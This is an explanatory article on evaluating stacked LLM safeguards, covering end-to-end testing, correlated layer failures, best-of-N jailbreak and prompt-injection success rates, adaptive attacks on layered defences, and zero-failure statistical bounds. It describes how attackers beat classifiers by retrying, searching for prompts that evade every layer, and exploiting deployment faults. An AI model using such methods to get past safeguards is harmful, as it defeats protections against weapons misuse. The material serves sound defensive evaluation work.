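# Testing a whole AI safeguard stack versus multiplying per-layer results

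## Safeguard stacks and two ways to estimate their bypass rate

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually place several safeguards between a user and a harmful answer. One filter may screen the request before it reaches the model, the model is trained to decline some requests, and another filter may screen the answer before the user sees it. Before a release, evaluators have to estimate how often a harmful attempt will get past all of these safeguards. They can attack the assembled system many times and count the successes, or they can measure each safeguard separately and multiply the bypass rates. With two safeguards that each let through one attempt in twenty, the multiplied figure can be too low by a factor of twenty.

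### Layers, misses and bypasses

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built around its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to keep people from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A prompt first reaches an input classifier, a language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful requests. If the classifier passes the prompt, Claude reads it and may refuse. If Claude answers, an output classifier scores the answer as Claude produces it and stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold.

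A *safeguard stack* is a set of safeguards arranged so that a harmful attempt succeeds only if every one of them lets it through. Each safeguard is a *layer*, and Claude's own refusals count as one. A layer that lets a harmful attempt through has *missed* it. A *bypass* is an attempt that gets past the whole stack and produces the harmful result, and the *bypass rate* is the probability that an attempt drawn from a stated population of attacks is a bypass. The population must be stated because the same stack will have very different bypass rates against blunt requests and against prompts that skilled people have spent days refining.

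*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a filter model called Jev, sorts every prompt into one of four outcomes: the filter blocks it at the input, the model refuses, the filter blocks the output, or the user gets an answer. This makes the difference between a miss and a bypass easy to see, because only an answered prompt can be a bypass. Not every answered prompt is one, since the answer may be vague or beside the point. A *grader*, which can be a person or a program, has to judge the answer. Sharma and colleagues used a language model with a scoring sheet for each question. They counted an attack as successful when the answer scored at least half as well as the average answer from a model without safeguards.

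Whether two safeguards form a stack depends on how the developer connects them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more, which decides whether to refuse. This saves a great deal of computation, but an attempt gets through if *either* classifier misses it, so the cascade should be treated as one layer when estimating a bypass rate. If each classifier missed 5% of attempts and their errors were independent, the cascade would miss 9.75%, not the 0.25% given by multiplying the two rates.

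### Counting bypasses or multiplying misses

An *end-to-end test* is an attempt to bypass the whole stack as deployed, scored only by whether it succeeds. The evaluator makes many such attempts and reports the share that succeed, regardless of which layers stop the others or why.

The alternative is for the evaluator to measure each layer's miss rate separately, then combine these *per-layer estimates*, usually by multiplying them. This gives a *composed estimate* of the bypass rate without attacking the assembled stack.

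If two layers each miss 5% of the same 10,000 attempts, the first lets 500 through. If the second layer misses 5% of those 500, 25 attempts get past both layers and the bypass rate is 0.25%, which is the result of multiplying the two miss rates. If both layers miss the same 500 attempts, the bypass rate is 5% and the second layer adds no protection. If they miss none of the same attempts, nothing gets through. All three cases are consistent with the two measurements of 5%. An end-to-end test measures the actual bypass rate, which can be anywhere from 0 to 5% (assuming that every attempt both layers miss produces the harmful result).

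Multiplying the layers' miss rates is correct under *independence*, which means that one layer's miss does not change the probability that another misses the same attempt. In the opposite case, *complete overlap*, every attempt that the better layer misses also gets past the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of overlap in which a request is in Telugu but written with another alphabet. If the input classifier cannot parse it, the output classifier probably cannot either. The stack's design can also cause overlap. In the Jev study's selective configuration, the filter checks an answer only when the prompt's harmfulness score falls in a middle band. Harmful prompts that score below the band, which are the input filter's most confident misses, skip the second check and so become output misses too.

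One form of multiplication, unlike the shortcut, does not require independence. Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of the queries written by red-teamers (people invited to attack the system) against versions with more and more of the stack in place. The last column below is calculated from their approximate figures.

| Version of the system | Attack success | Share of the previous row's successes that remain |
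|---|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% | – |
| With the model's own refusals | 14% | 7 in 8 |
| With the input classifier added | 2% | 1 in 7 |
| With the output classifier added | 0.5% | 1 in 4 |

Multiplying 16% by the three shares must give 0.5%, because each share describes what a layer does with attempts that have already beaten the earlier ones. The output classifier's "1 in 4" is therefore a poor guide to how it performs on attempts in general. To measure these shares, the researchers had to run attacks against the partly assembled stack, which is most of the work of an end-to-end test. A composed estimate instead uses the miss rate of each layer tested by itself, which is justified if the layers' misses are independent.

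The 0.5% figure should not be generalized far beyond this test. Even the model without safety training complied with only 16% of these queries. The researchers think this is probably because red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. The prototype they attacked was also strict enough to refuse about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic.

End-to-end tests also expose faults that aren't in any single layer. One red-teamer's report in the same programme first appeared to show a complete defeat of the system. Anthropic traced it to a deployment error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error and counted the answer as caught.

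### The exact relation for two layers

When two layers receive the same input, the gap between the multiplied figure and the true one has an exact form. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two miss rates. Then

**joint miss rate = p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))**

For each layer, an attempt counts as 1 if the layer misses it and 0 if the layer catches it. The symbol φ (phi) is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two layers' values. It is positive when the layers tend to miss the same attempts and negative when they tend to miss different ones. It is zero exactly when the misses are independent, and the formula then reduces to p₁·p₂.

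The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The product of an attempt's two scores is 1 only if both layers missed, so the average of that product over all attempts is the joint miss rate. Subtracting p₁·p₂ from the joint miss rate gives the covariance of the two columns. A column of ones and zeros with average p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). Substituting these into the definition and rearranging gives the formula.

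For two layers that each miss 5%, it yields the following.

| φ | Joint miss rate | Compared with multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0% | no joint misses |
| 0 | 0.25% | equal |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 2.9 times |
| 0.3 | 1.68% | 6.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2.63% | 10.5 times |
| 1 | 5% | 20 times |

A correlation of 0.1 would be considered weak in most fields, but here it nearly triples the bypass rate. The relative increase is larger when the layers are better. If each layer misses only 1%, multiplication gives a bypass rate of 0.01%, while a φ of 0.1 gives 0.109%, about eleven times as much. Correlations well above 0.1 occur in practice. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two language-model judges together missed 5.2% of harmful actions, where multiplication predicted 1.1%.

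*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses the same identity and points out two limits. First, the identity describes layers that judge the same input side by side, whereas a deployed stack usually runs its layers in sequence, and a layer that rewrites the prompt or adds text to it changes what the next one receives. Second, φ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal, so a low φ can still mean complete overlap. Yang's formula for the highest possible φ gives about 0.20 for layers that miss 1% and 20%. At that value, the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

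If an evaluator knows two layers' miss rates but not φ, the lowest safe upper bound on their joint miss rate is the smaller of the two rates, because the layers can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, illustrates the same limit with two events drawn as circles inside a square of area 1. The circles have areas 0.29 and 0.22. If the events are independent, the overlap is 0.29 × 0.22, or 0.0638. But the areas don't determine where the circles lie, so the overlap can be anything from 0, if they don't touch, to 0.22, if the smaller lies wholly inside the larger.

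The same reasoning applies to a published figure for one layer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stack of model refusals, classifiers around the model, and detection after the fact, and reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of cyber jailbreak evaluations. The remaining 8.5% is a per-layer estimate. It is also the highest bypass rate the whole stack could have on those requests, provided that the other layers do not change how the model responds to them. The refusal rate alone is not enough to determine how far below 8.5% the stack's bypass rate is.

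### What "95% confidence" promises

Both methods rely on samples, so either result needs a margin for sampling error. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent end-to-end tests and sees no bypass. The true bypass rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, each test would have a 0.99 probability of showing no bypass, and the probability of seeing none in all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At any higher rate, that result would be even less likely. The evaluator therefore reports 1% as an upper bound at 95% confidence. This is a *zero-failure bound*, the highest bypass rate still compatible, at the stated confidence, with having seen no bypass in the tests.

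The 95% describes the procedure. An evaluator who uses it on many stacks will report a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of cases. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular stack's bypass rate is below 1%. Suppose 1,000 stacks all have a true rate of 2%. About two of them will go through 300 tests without a bypass, and the evaluator will wrongly report that their rates are below 1%. The procedure is still working as described, because its bounds are wrong for well under 5% of the 1,000 stacks. To calculate the probability that one particular stack's rate is below 1%, the evaluator would also need a pre-test estimate of how good such stacks tend to be.

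The bound also does not cover attacks outside the population that the evaluator sampled, or account for any harmful answers that the grader mistook for harmless ones.

Bounds matter just as much when a test finds a few failures. Cunningham and colleagues recorded 13 serious failures in 695,000 red-team queries against an older system with separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against one that judged the answer together with the prompt. The second rate is about half the first. But even if every query counted as an independent test, two failures in 226,000 would be compatible at 95% confidence with a rate of roughly 0.028 per thousand queries, higher than the 0.019 measured for the older system.

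Per-layer estimates have confidence bounds too, but those bounds do not cover the assumption that the layers fail independently. An evaluator could measure each of the two 5% layers separately on a million attempts, know both miss rates to several decimal places, and still not know where between 0 and 5% the stack's bypass rate lies. Attacking the assembled stack measures that rate directly but takes more tests. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.25% takes about 1,200 attempts with no bypass, and a lower *target rate* (the bypass rate that the evaluator must show the stack does not exceed) takes more. Multiplying needs only a few hundred attempts per layer, but it assumes independence, which attempts against each layer alone cannot test.

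## Deciding what counts as one test and which attacks to include

An evaluator who plans to run 1,200 attempts has to decide what counts as one attempt. It could be a single prompt. It could also be a harmful task, where the tester may send up to 50 prompts and succeeds if any of them works, or a campaign, which includes everything one attacker tries over days or weeks. The same stack's bypass rate can differ by a factor of nearly a thousand depending on this choice.

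### Prompts, tasks and campaigns

Suppose each prompt has a 0.01% chance of getting past the stack. An attacker who sends 1,000 prompts fails with all of them with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. That leaves a 9.5% chance that at least one gets through. In general, if each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

**1 − (1 − p)^K**

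*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per try. Over 90 tries, the chance of at least one success grows to about 60%, although the attack is no more effective on any single try.

Published attack success rates often measure the fraction of requests that were broken, where a request counts as broken if any of the allowed responses is harmful. The rate therefore depends on how many responses the tester allowed. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, an older open-weight model, using a grader that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. In their main benchmark, the grader found no harmful answers to 50 plainly worded requests. When they sent each of the same requests 100 times, the grader counted half of them as broken.

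The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, which is false when some requests are harder than others. Suppose one request in ten has a 10% chance of working on each try and the other nine never work. The average chance per try is 1%, so the formula predicts a 63% success rate after 100 tries. The true rate levels off at 10%, because by then nearly every request that can work has worked.

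Measurements of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, show a similar pattern. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column applies the formula to each model's single-try rate.

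| Model | Tries allowed | Measured success | Success if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 3.1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the levelling-off by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). For large N, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries shrinks in proportion to N^−α, where a smaller α means more of the requests are very hard. With α at 0.4, a value they use in a simulation, ten times as many tries cuts the unbroken share by a factor of only 2.5. If all requests were equally hard, the share would shrink exponentially.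 The fitted α applies only to a particular set of requests, attack, model and grader, so an evaluator can't reuse it for another stack.

Tries can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. Someone who reads each refusal and revises the next prompt may have a better chance on the hundredth try than on the first, in which case the formula gives too low a figure. A prompt that works for one task may also work for others. The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long it takes to find such a "universal jailbreak". According to UKTN (2025), that time rose from minutes in earlier tests to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase.

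The unit should match the claim the evaluator wants to make. A per-prompt rate supports claims about traffic, such as how many harmful prompts in a million get through. To make a claim about how many attackers succeed, the evaluator needs to test whole campaigns or argue that the tries within a campaign are close to independent. Campaigns are slow and need skilled people, so evaluators can run far fewer campaigns than single prompts.

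### From yearly harm to a target rate

A target rate should come from the amount of harm someone is prepared to tolerate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) connects the two with an elaborate method it calls an uplift model. The developer first estimates how much harm would occur without the AI system, based on the time needed to cause it and the number of novices willing to spend that time. Testers then measure how long an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses the result to estimate the harm with the system in use. The difference between the two estimates is the added risk, measured for example in expected deaths a year or financial damage.

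A simpler conversion needs four inputs. All four values here are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Harmful events tolerated | 0.1 a year (one in ten years) |
| Chance that a bypass leads to a harmful event | 1% |
| Serious attackers | 100 a year |
| Prompts sent by each attacker | 1,000 a year |

If one bypass in a hundred leads to a harmful event, a tolerance of 0.1 events a year allows 10 bypasses a year. The attackers together send 100,000 prompts, so the target rate is 10 in 100,000, or 0.01% per prompt.

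The evaluator could instead use the campaign as the unit, and assume that an attacker who gets through at least once has a 1% chance of causing a harmful event. Ten successful attackers out of 100 are then tolerable, so the target is 10% per campaign. This nearly matches the per-prompt target if tries are independent, since 0.01% per prompt gives 9.5% per campaign. The targets can differ if tries are related, because ten bypasses a year could all come from one attacker who found a prompt that works repeatedly. In that case, only 1% of campaigns succeed.

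Safeguard tests don't provide any of these inputs. If the chance that a bypass leads to harm is 10% instead of 1%, the target falls to 0.001% per prompt, and an error in the number of attackers has the same proportional effect. Suspending the accounts of people who send flagged prompts reduces the number of prompts each attacker can send. This makes a higher bypass rate per prompt tolerable but doesn't change the rate itself. A developer who relies on suspensions should say so when setting the target and check that attackers can't open new accounts.

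### Which attack each layer faces

The choice of attack affects per-layer estimates in a less obvious way. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that researchers tend to confuse when asking whether safeguards fail together.

| Quantity | What the attacker does | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-level co-vulnerability | Prepares a separate attack on each layer for the same harmful task | Whether the same tasks get past each layer |
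| Prompt-level co-failure | Sends the same prompt to every layer | Whether the layers miss the same input |
| Assembled-stack residual | Attacks the whole stack as deployed | The bypass rate that this attacker achieves |

Suppose a stack has a filter that blocks text that doesn't read naturally and a classifier that judges what a prompt is asking for. Testers attack each layer separately on the same 100 harmful tasks, and both layers fail on the same 80. The failed tasks overlap completely, but the testers used different prompts in the two attacks. Reading naturally gets a prompt past the filter but doesn't help it past the classifier. If each layer catches every prompt that beat the other, none of the prompts gets past both. The reverse can also happen, with little overlap between tasks and a lot between prompts.

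Neither result predicts what happens when someone attacks the assembled stack, because the attacker needs one prompt that gets past both layers at once. Such prompts may be rare even when each layer is easy to beat alone, so the stack may be stronger than the overlap between tasks suggests. But the attacker can search for them directly, which nobody did when attacking the layers separately, and this could make the stack weaker than the results on shared prompts suggest.

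Researchers normally evaluate safeguards one at a time, and an adaptive attacker uses different prompts against each. The formula for the joint miss rate requires the safeguards to face the same input, so miss rates from these tests don't belong in it, even if the evaluator has a good value for φ. Alotaibi and Ahmed report a mistake of this kind in an earlier version of their own paper, which measured the overlap between tasks and described it as safeguards failing on the same inputs.

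The overlap between tasks helps a developer find the kinds of harm that no layer handles well. An evaluator needs results on shared prompts to check whether the layers fail independently. Measuring the bypass rate requires attacking the assembled stack.

### Fixing the configuration

An evaluator also has to decide exactly which system to test, including the order of its safeguards and their thresholds. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their seven safeguards in a fixed order and treated any other order as a different system, to which their results would not transfer. They set the thresholds of several filters to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but one of these filters then blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark. A report that describes a filter only as "set to a 1% false-alarm rate" is therefore incomplete. It also needs to include the threshold and the data used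 to choose it.

Test results also depend on how users reach the model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. An evaluator who tests only claude.ai therefore doesn't learn what API customers can do.

Larger differences appear between kinds of task. VentureBeat gives prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings, which differ too much for an average to describe either one. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without those safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without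 them and 57.1% with them.

The model itself can change during a test. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus to judge proposed actions but received an older version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was a field that recorded which model had answered. The older version judged 79% of the harmful cases in one collection and 32% in another, so a comparison between the two collections was partly a comparison between two models. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by logging which model answered each call. The name in a configuration file is not enough, because a provider can assign the same name to a new model.

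Even with the version fixed, the same prompt can produce different responses. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran identical prompts on a model set to always pick its most probable next token, 6.3% of the responses differed. They trace this to near-ties between tokens, which small arithmetic differences can settle either way. A prompt that the stack stopped once may get through the next time, so a test plan should specify whether the tester may repeat it.

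### Escalations and other unclear outcomes

Some layers can pass an attempt to a person for review instead of allowing or stopping it. This escalation may well prevent the harm, and so count as a stop, if a reviewer looks at every escalated case before anything is released or carried out. It doesn't count as a stop if nobody is there to review the case and the system goes ahead anyway.

Yang scored every result twice, first counting escalations to human reviewers as caught and then counting them as missed, and five of the study's conclusions reversed. One judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions under the first method, the lowest rate of the four judges, but an ordinary 9.8% under the second. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so could not say which figure was right.

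The best solution is to treat the reviewer as another layer with its own miss rate. That judge let 8 of 560 harmful actions through outright and escalated 47. If a reviewer wrongly approved one escalated case in ten (an assumed rate), about 4.7 more would go through, and the judge and reviewer together would miss about 2.3%. An end-to-end test of such a stack should include the reviewers, working at their usual pace and with their usual caseload, because people who know they are looking at a few test cases may be more careful than people with hundreds in the queue. If the evaluator can't include the reviewers, the report should give both figures.

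The evaluator also has to define a harmful result before counting any. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. These attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases under a rule that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but in only 2.7% under a grader that looked for specific and convincing answers. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. The first rule is a legitimate measure of how often a model avoids a stock refusal, but it is unsuitable as a bypass rate.

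### The attacks behind a rate

Every bypass rate depends on the attacks used as well as the stack tested. Yang's rule-based layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in the two collections closest to its design and 53% in a third, without any attacker trying to exploit it. Changing the attacker can matter just as much. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a guard model let through 3% of one program's attacks and 19% of another's, although the second program tried far fewer candidates. Neither figure is the guard model's true miss rate, and an evaluator who had run only one of the programs would not have known that the other result was possible.

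*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports a 0% success rate for standard attacks against a pipeline of safeguards and 71% for an attack designed for layered defences.

A failure rate measured on a sample of attacks is not an upper bound on an adaptive attacker's success rate. A zero-failure bound applies only to the population the evaluator sampled, and an adaptive attacker doesn't draw from that population. If one prompt in 10,000 gets through, the attacker looks for that prompt and can reuse it once they find it. Multiplying per-layer results doesn't remove this limitation, because every miss rate in the product also comes from a sample. End-to-end tests have the same limitation, because sending 10,000 ordinary prompts to the assembled stack shows little about how it would hold up against someone who spends a month studying it.

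Evaluators should run an adaptive attack themselves if the stack will face determined attackers. The result applies only to that attacker and that amount of effort, so someone with more time or a better idea might still succeed where the test attack failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that none of 300 attacks got past one of their stacks. They reported "no successful attack found within the stated search budget" and declined to call it a measured zero.

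Results that state the attacker and the search budget can be compared, even though no evaluator can test every possible attacker. *Fair ASR* (2026) defines the success rate at budget B as the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds within B calls to the target model. Plotting this rate for every budget from 1 to B shows how quickly success grows as the attacker makes more calls. In the benchmark that Schneier on Security quotes, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5. This is good evidence that Opus 5 resists those attacks better, though a more inventive attacker might succeed more often against both models.

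If two attacks don't have the same budget, the weaker one can appear stronger. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, another open-weight model. The first could draw up to 25 responses per request and the second only one, and the first led by 32 percentage points. When the researchers allowed each attack five responses, the first trailed by 50 points. They had also cut the first attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

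Giving every attack the same budget can still mislead if the evaluator tests only one budget, because the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another after one try but a higher one after fifteen. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that equal numbers of calls don't mean equal effort, because some attacks do a great deal of computation, or consult other models, before they send anything to the target.

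A useful description of the attacker should therefore include, along with the number of prompts, what the testers knew about the stack, what they could see after a failed attempt, how skilled they were and how long they worked. Another evaluator can check a claim such as "Five experienced testers with ordinary user accounts spent 40 hours each and found no bypass", or repeat the test on a different stack. The result doesn't show that another tester with 400 hours would also fail.

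## How many tests without a bypass a low target requires

Once an evaluator has chosen the unit of testing, the attacks and the configuration, the number of tests needed depends on the target bypass rate and the confidence level. Showing with 95% confidence that a stack's bypass rate is no higher than 0.01% requires 29,956 tests without a bypass. A single bypass raises the requirement to about 47,400 tests, and even a stack whose true rate is well below the target has a fair chance of producing one.

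### Deriving the count

Call a test *clean* if it ends without a bypass. If the stack's true bypass rate is p, one test is clean with probability 1 − p. When the tests are independent and p stays the same throughout, the probability that all n tests are clean is

**(1 − p)^n**

The evaluator chooses n so that a stack exactly at the target rate would rarely produce a clean run. "Rarely" means with probability α, which is 1 minus the confidence: 0.05 for 95% and 0.01 for 99%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to α and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(α), so

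**n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)**

rounded up to a whole test. The same n covers every stack that is worse than the target. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, use this formula for software that estimates the ages of shoppers. Showing at 95% confidence that the software passes fewer than 5% of under-age customers as adults takes 59 under-age faces without an error, which they round up to 60.

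When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the required number of tests without a bypass is about 3/p. Conversely, n such tests give an upper bound on p of about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) point out in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* that the rule is conservative, because it always gives a slightly higher bound than the exact formula.

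| Target rate | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 0.0001% | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

A target ten times lower requires ten times as many tests, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more. Accepting less confidence therefore doesn't reduce the number of tests much. Even at 90% confidence, a target of 0.01% requires 23,025 tests without a bypass.

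Some published bounds come from two-sided intervals, which split the 5% chance of error evenly between the two ends. With no bypasses in n tests, the upper bound is then about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, so anyone comparing two reports should check whether each one uses a one-sided or a two-sided interval.

All these counts assume independent tests and a grader that catches every bypass. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that relying on independence when it is in doubt can make a record with no failures look far better than it is. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found that two driving datasets were too small to confirm any of their target limits when each recording, rather than each frame, counted as one observation.

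### What a bypass does to the bound

If the evaluator finds one bypass in 2,995 tests, the observed rate is 0.033%, a third of a 0.1% target. But the result no longer shows that the stack meets that target.

The *Clopper–Pearson bound* extends the zero-failure calculation to this case. With k bypasses in n tests, the evaluator finds the rate p at which k or fewer bypasses would occur with probability α:

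**Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i) = α, summed over i from 0 to k**

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests are bypasses. When k = 0, only the term (1 − p)^n remains, and the equation reduces to the zero-failure formula.

| Bypasses found | Approximate 95% bound | Bound after 2,995 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.100% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.158% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.210% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.259% |

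The method is exact for any sample size, but a small sample still gives a wide interval. *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (Sorzano, Tabas-Madrid and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a treatment that works on one animal out of five. The two-sided 95% interval for the true response rate runs from 0.5% to 71.6%.

### The chance that a good stack fails

A zero-failure test often fails a stack that meets the target, although it rarely passes one that misses it. If the target is 0.1% and the stack's true rate is 0.01%, the chance that all 2,995 tests are clean is 0.9999²⁹⁹⁵, or 74%, so about one such stack in four fails. A stack with a true rate of 0.05% also meets the target but passes only 22% of the time.

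The chance of passing is roughly 0.05^r, where r is the true bypass rate divided by the target. For a 90% chance of passing, the true rate must be about 1/28 of the target. Requiring more confidence lowers the chance of passing. With the 4,603 tests needed for 99% confidence, the stack with a true rate of 0.01% passes only 63% of the time.

The evaluator can reduce the risk by running more tests and deciding beforehand to accept a few bypasses. Under each plan below, a stack exactly at the 0.1% target has a 5% chance of passing.

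| Bypasses allowed | Tests | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.01% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 99% | 46% |
| 12 | about 19,400 | almost 100% | 82% |

Planning therefore requires an estimate of the stack's actual bypass rate as well as a target. If the developer expects a rate around a tenth of the target, it is reasonable to run 1,747 extra tests to cut the risk of failing by chance from 26% to 8%. If the expected rate is half the target, improving the stack may take less work than showing that it already meets the target. An earlier version of the stack or a small pilot run can provide the estimate.

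Ivrissimtzis and colleagues prefer to allow no failures. Their tests need few resources and are easy to repeat, and they argue that an allowance for failures is ambiguous because it may excuse either weaknesses in the software or faulty samples in the test set. This ambiguity matters less for a safeguard stack, where the evaluator can read each bypass and decide whether it was real. Deciding what to do about a real bypass is harder. One bypass in 4,742 tests may be statistically acceptable, but few developers would want to release a stack with a known way through it.

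### Fixing a fault and testing again

Suppose the first 2,000 tests are clean and test 2,001 is a bypass. The developer retrains a classifier to stop that attack, and the next 995 tests are clean. It would be a mistake to add the two clean runs and report 2,995 clean tests.

The 2,000 earlier tests were on a different stack, though, and retraining a classifier to stop one attack can make it worse at stopping another. Adding the runs together also leaves out every bypass, so any stack would eventually pass. If a stack let through 10% of attempts and none of the fixes worked, the evaluator would still collect 2,995 tests without a bypass after about 3,300 attempts.

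A stricter policy is to start again from zero after each fix. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines this policy for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Engineers had to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, where a demand is a situation that calls for a shutdown. The software therefore had to handle 4,603 demands in a row without a failure, and the full test was to be repeated after any fix.

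Littlewood and Wright object that this ignores the evidence from failures. A failure early in the test suggests that the software is poor, and even poor software will pass if engineers repeat the same test often enough. Similarly, if a safeguard stack's true bypass rate is exactly 0.1%, each run of 2,995 tests has a 5% chance of finding no bypass, and the chance that at least one of 14 runs finds none is 51%.

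One proposal is to count all the demands and failures so far, as if the fix had changed nothing. With one failure, the total must reach about 6,640 demands. A failure on the 1,000th demand then requires about 5,600 more without a failure, which is longer than the original test, but a failure near the end of that test requires only about 2,000 more. Littlewood and Wright consider this too lenient. They favour a rule based on predicted future performance, which always requires a longer failure-free run after a failure than the original test did.

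Neither rule covers a fix that makes the software worse. This acknowledged limitation is serious for a stack with a retrained classifier. A cautious evaluator can require either the number of further tests calculated under the cumulative rule or a full new test, whichever is longer.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

An evaluator can also mislead without fixing anything, by testing until the result looks good. Suppose the evaluator planned to run 2,995 tests, but one produces a bypass. The evaluator continues to 4,742 tests, where one bypass is acceptable, then to 6,294 and 7,752 if more bypasses appear. Each checkpoint alone gives a stack with a bypass rate of exactly 0.1% a 5% chance of passing. Using all four raises that chance to about 11%. If the evaluator keeps adding checkpoints indefinitely, the stack is certain to pass eventually.

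A sequential plan can allow a second look without raising the error rate, provided that the evaluator fixes the rules before the first test. Here is one for a 0.1% target at 95% confidence:

- Run 3,507 tests. If all are clean, the stack passes.
- If there is exactly one bypass, continue to 5,167 tests in total. If there is no second bypass, the stack passes.
- If a second bypass occurs at any point, the stack fails.

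A stack with a bypass rate of exactly 0.1% has a 3% chance of passing at the first look and a 2% chance at the second, so its total chance of passing stays at 5%. A stack with a rate of 0.01% passes 91% of the time, usually after 3,507 tests, compared with 74% in the plain zero-failure test. A stack with no bypasses needs 512 more tests to pass than it would in the plain test.

The order of the tests can matter too. In the nuclear case, engineers grouped the simulated demands by type for convenience, such as pipe breaks that cause a loss of coolant. Littlewood and Wright point out that the first failure in a grouped sequence may not be the first in a random one, so the engineers had to run the whole set before applying the rule. An evaluator who runs all the chemistry prompts before the cyber prompts should also finish the whole set first.

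The plan should also set the stack's thresholds before the test. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set the threshold for their age-estimation software after the test, just above the highest age it estimated for any under-age face, which guarantees that the test shows no failures. They warn that this can give a more optimistic assessment than choosing the threshold beforehand. A stack with several adjustable filters gives a developer even more ways to fit the safeguards to the test set.

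### The Bayesian version

To estimate the probability that a particular stack meets its target, the evaluator needs a *prior*, a distribution that describes how likely each bypass rate is before testing. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

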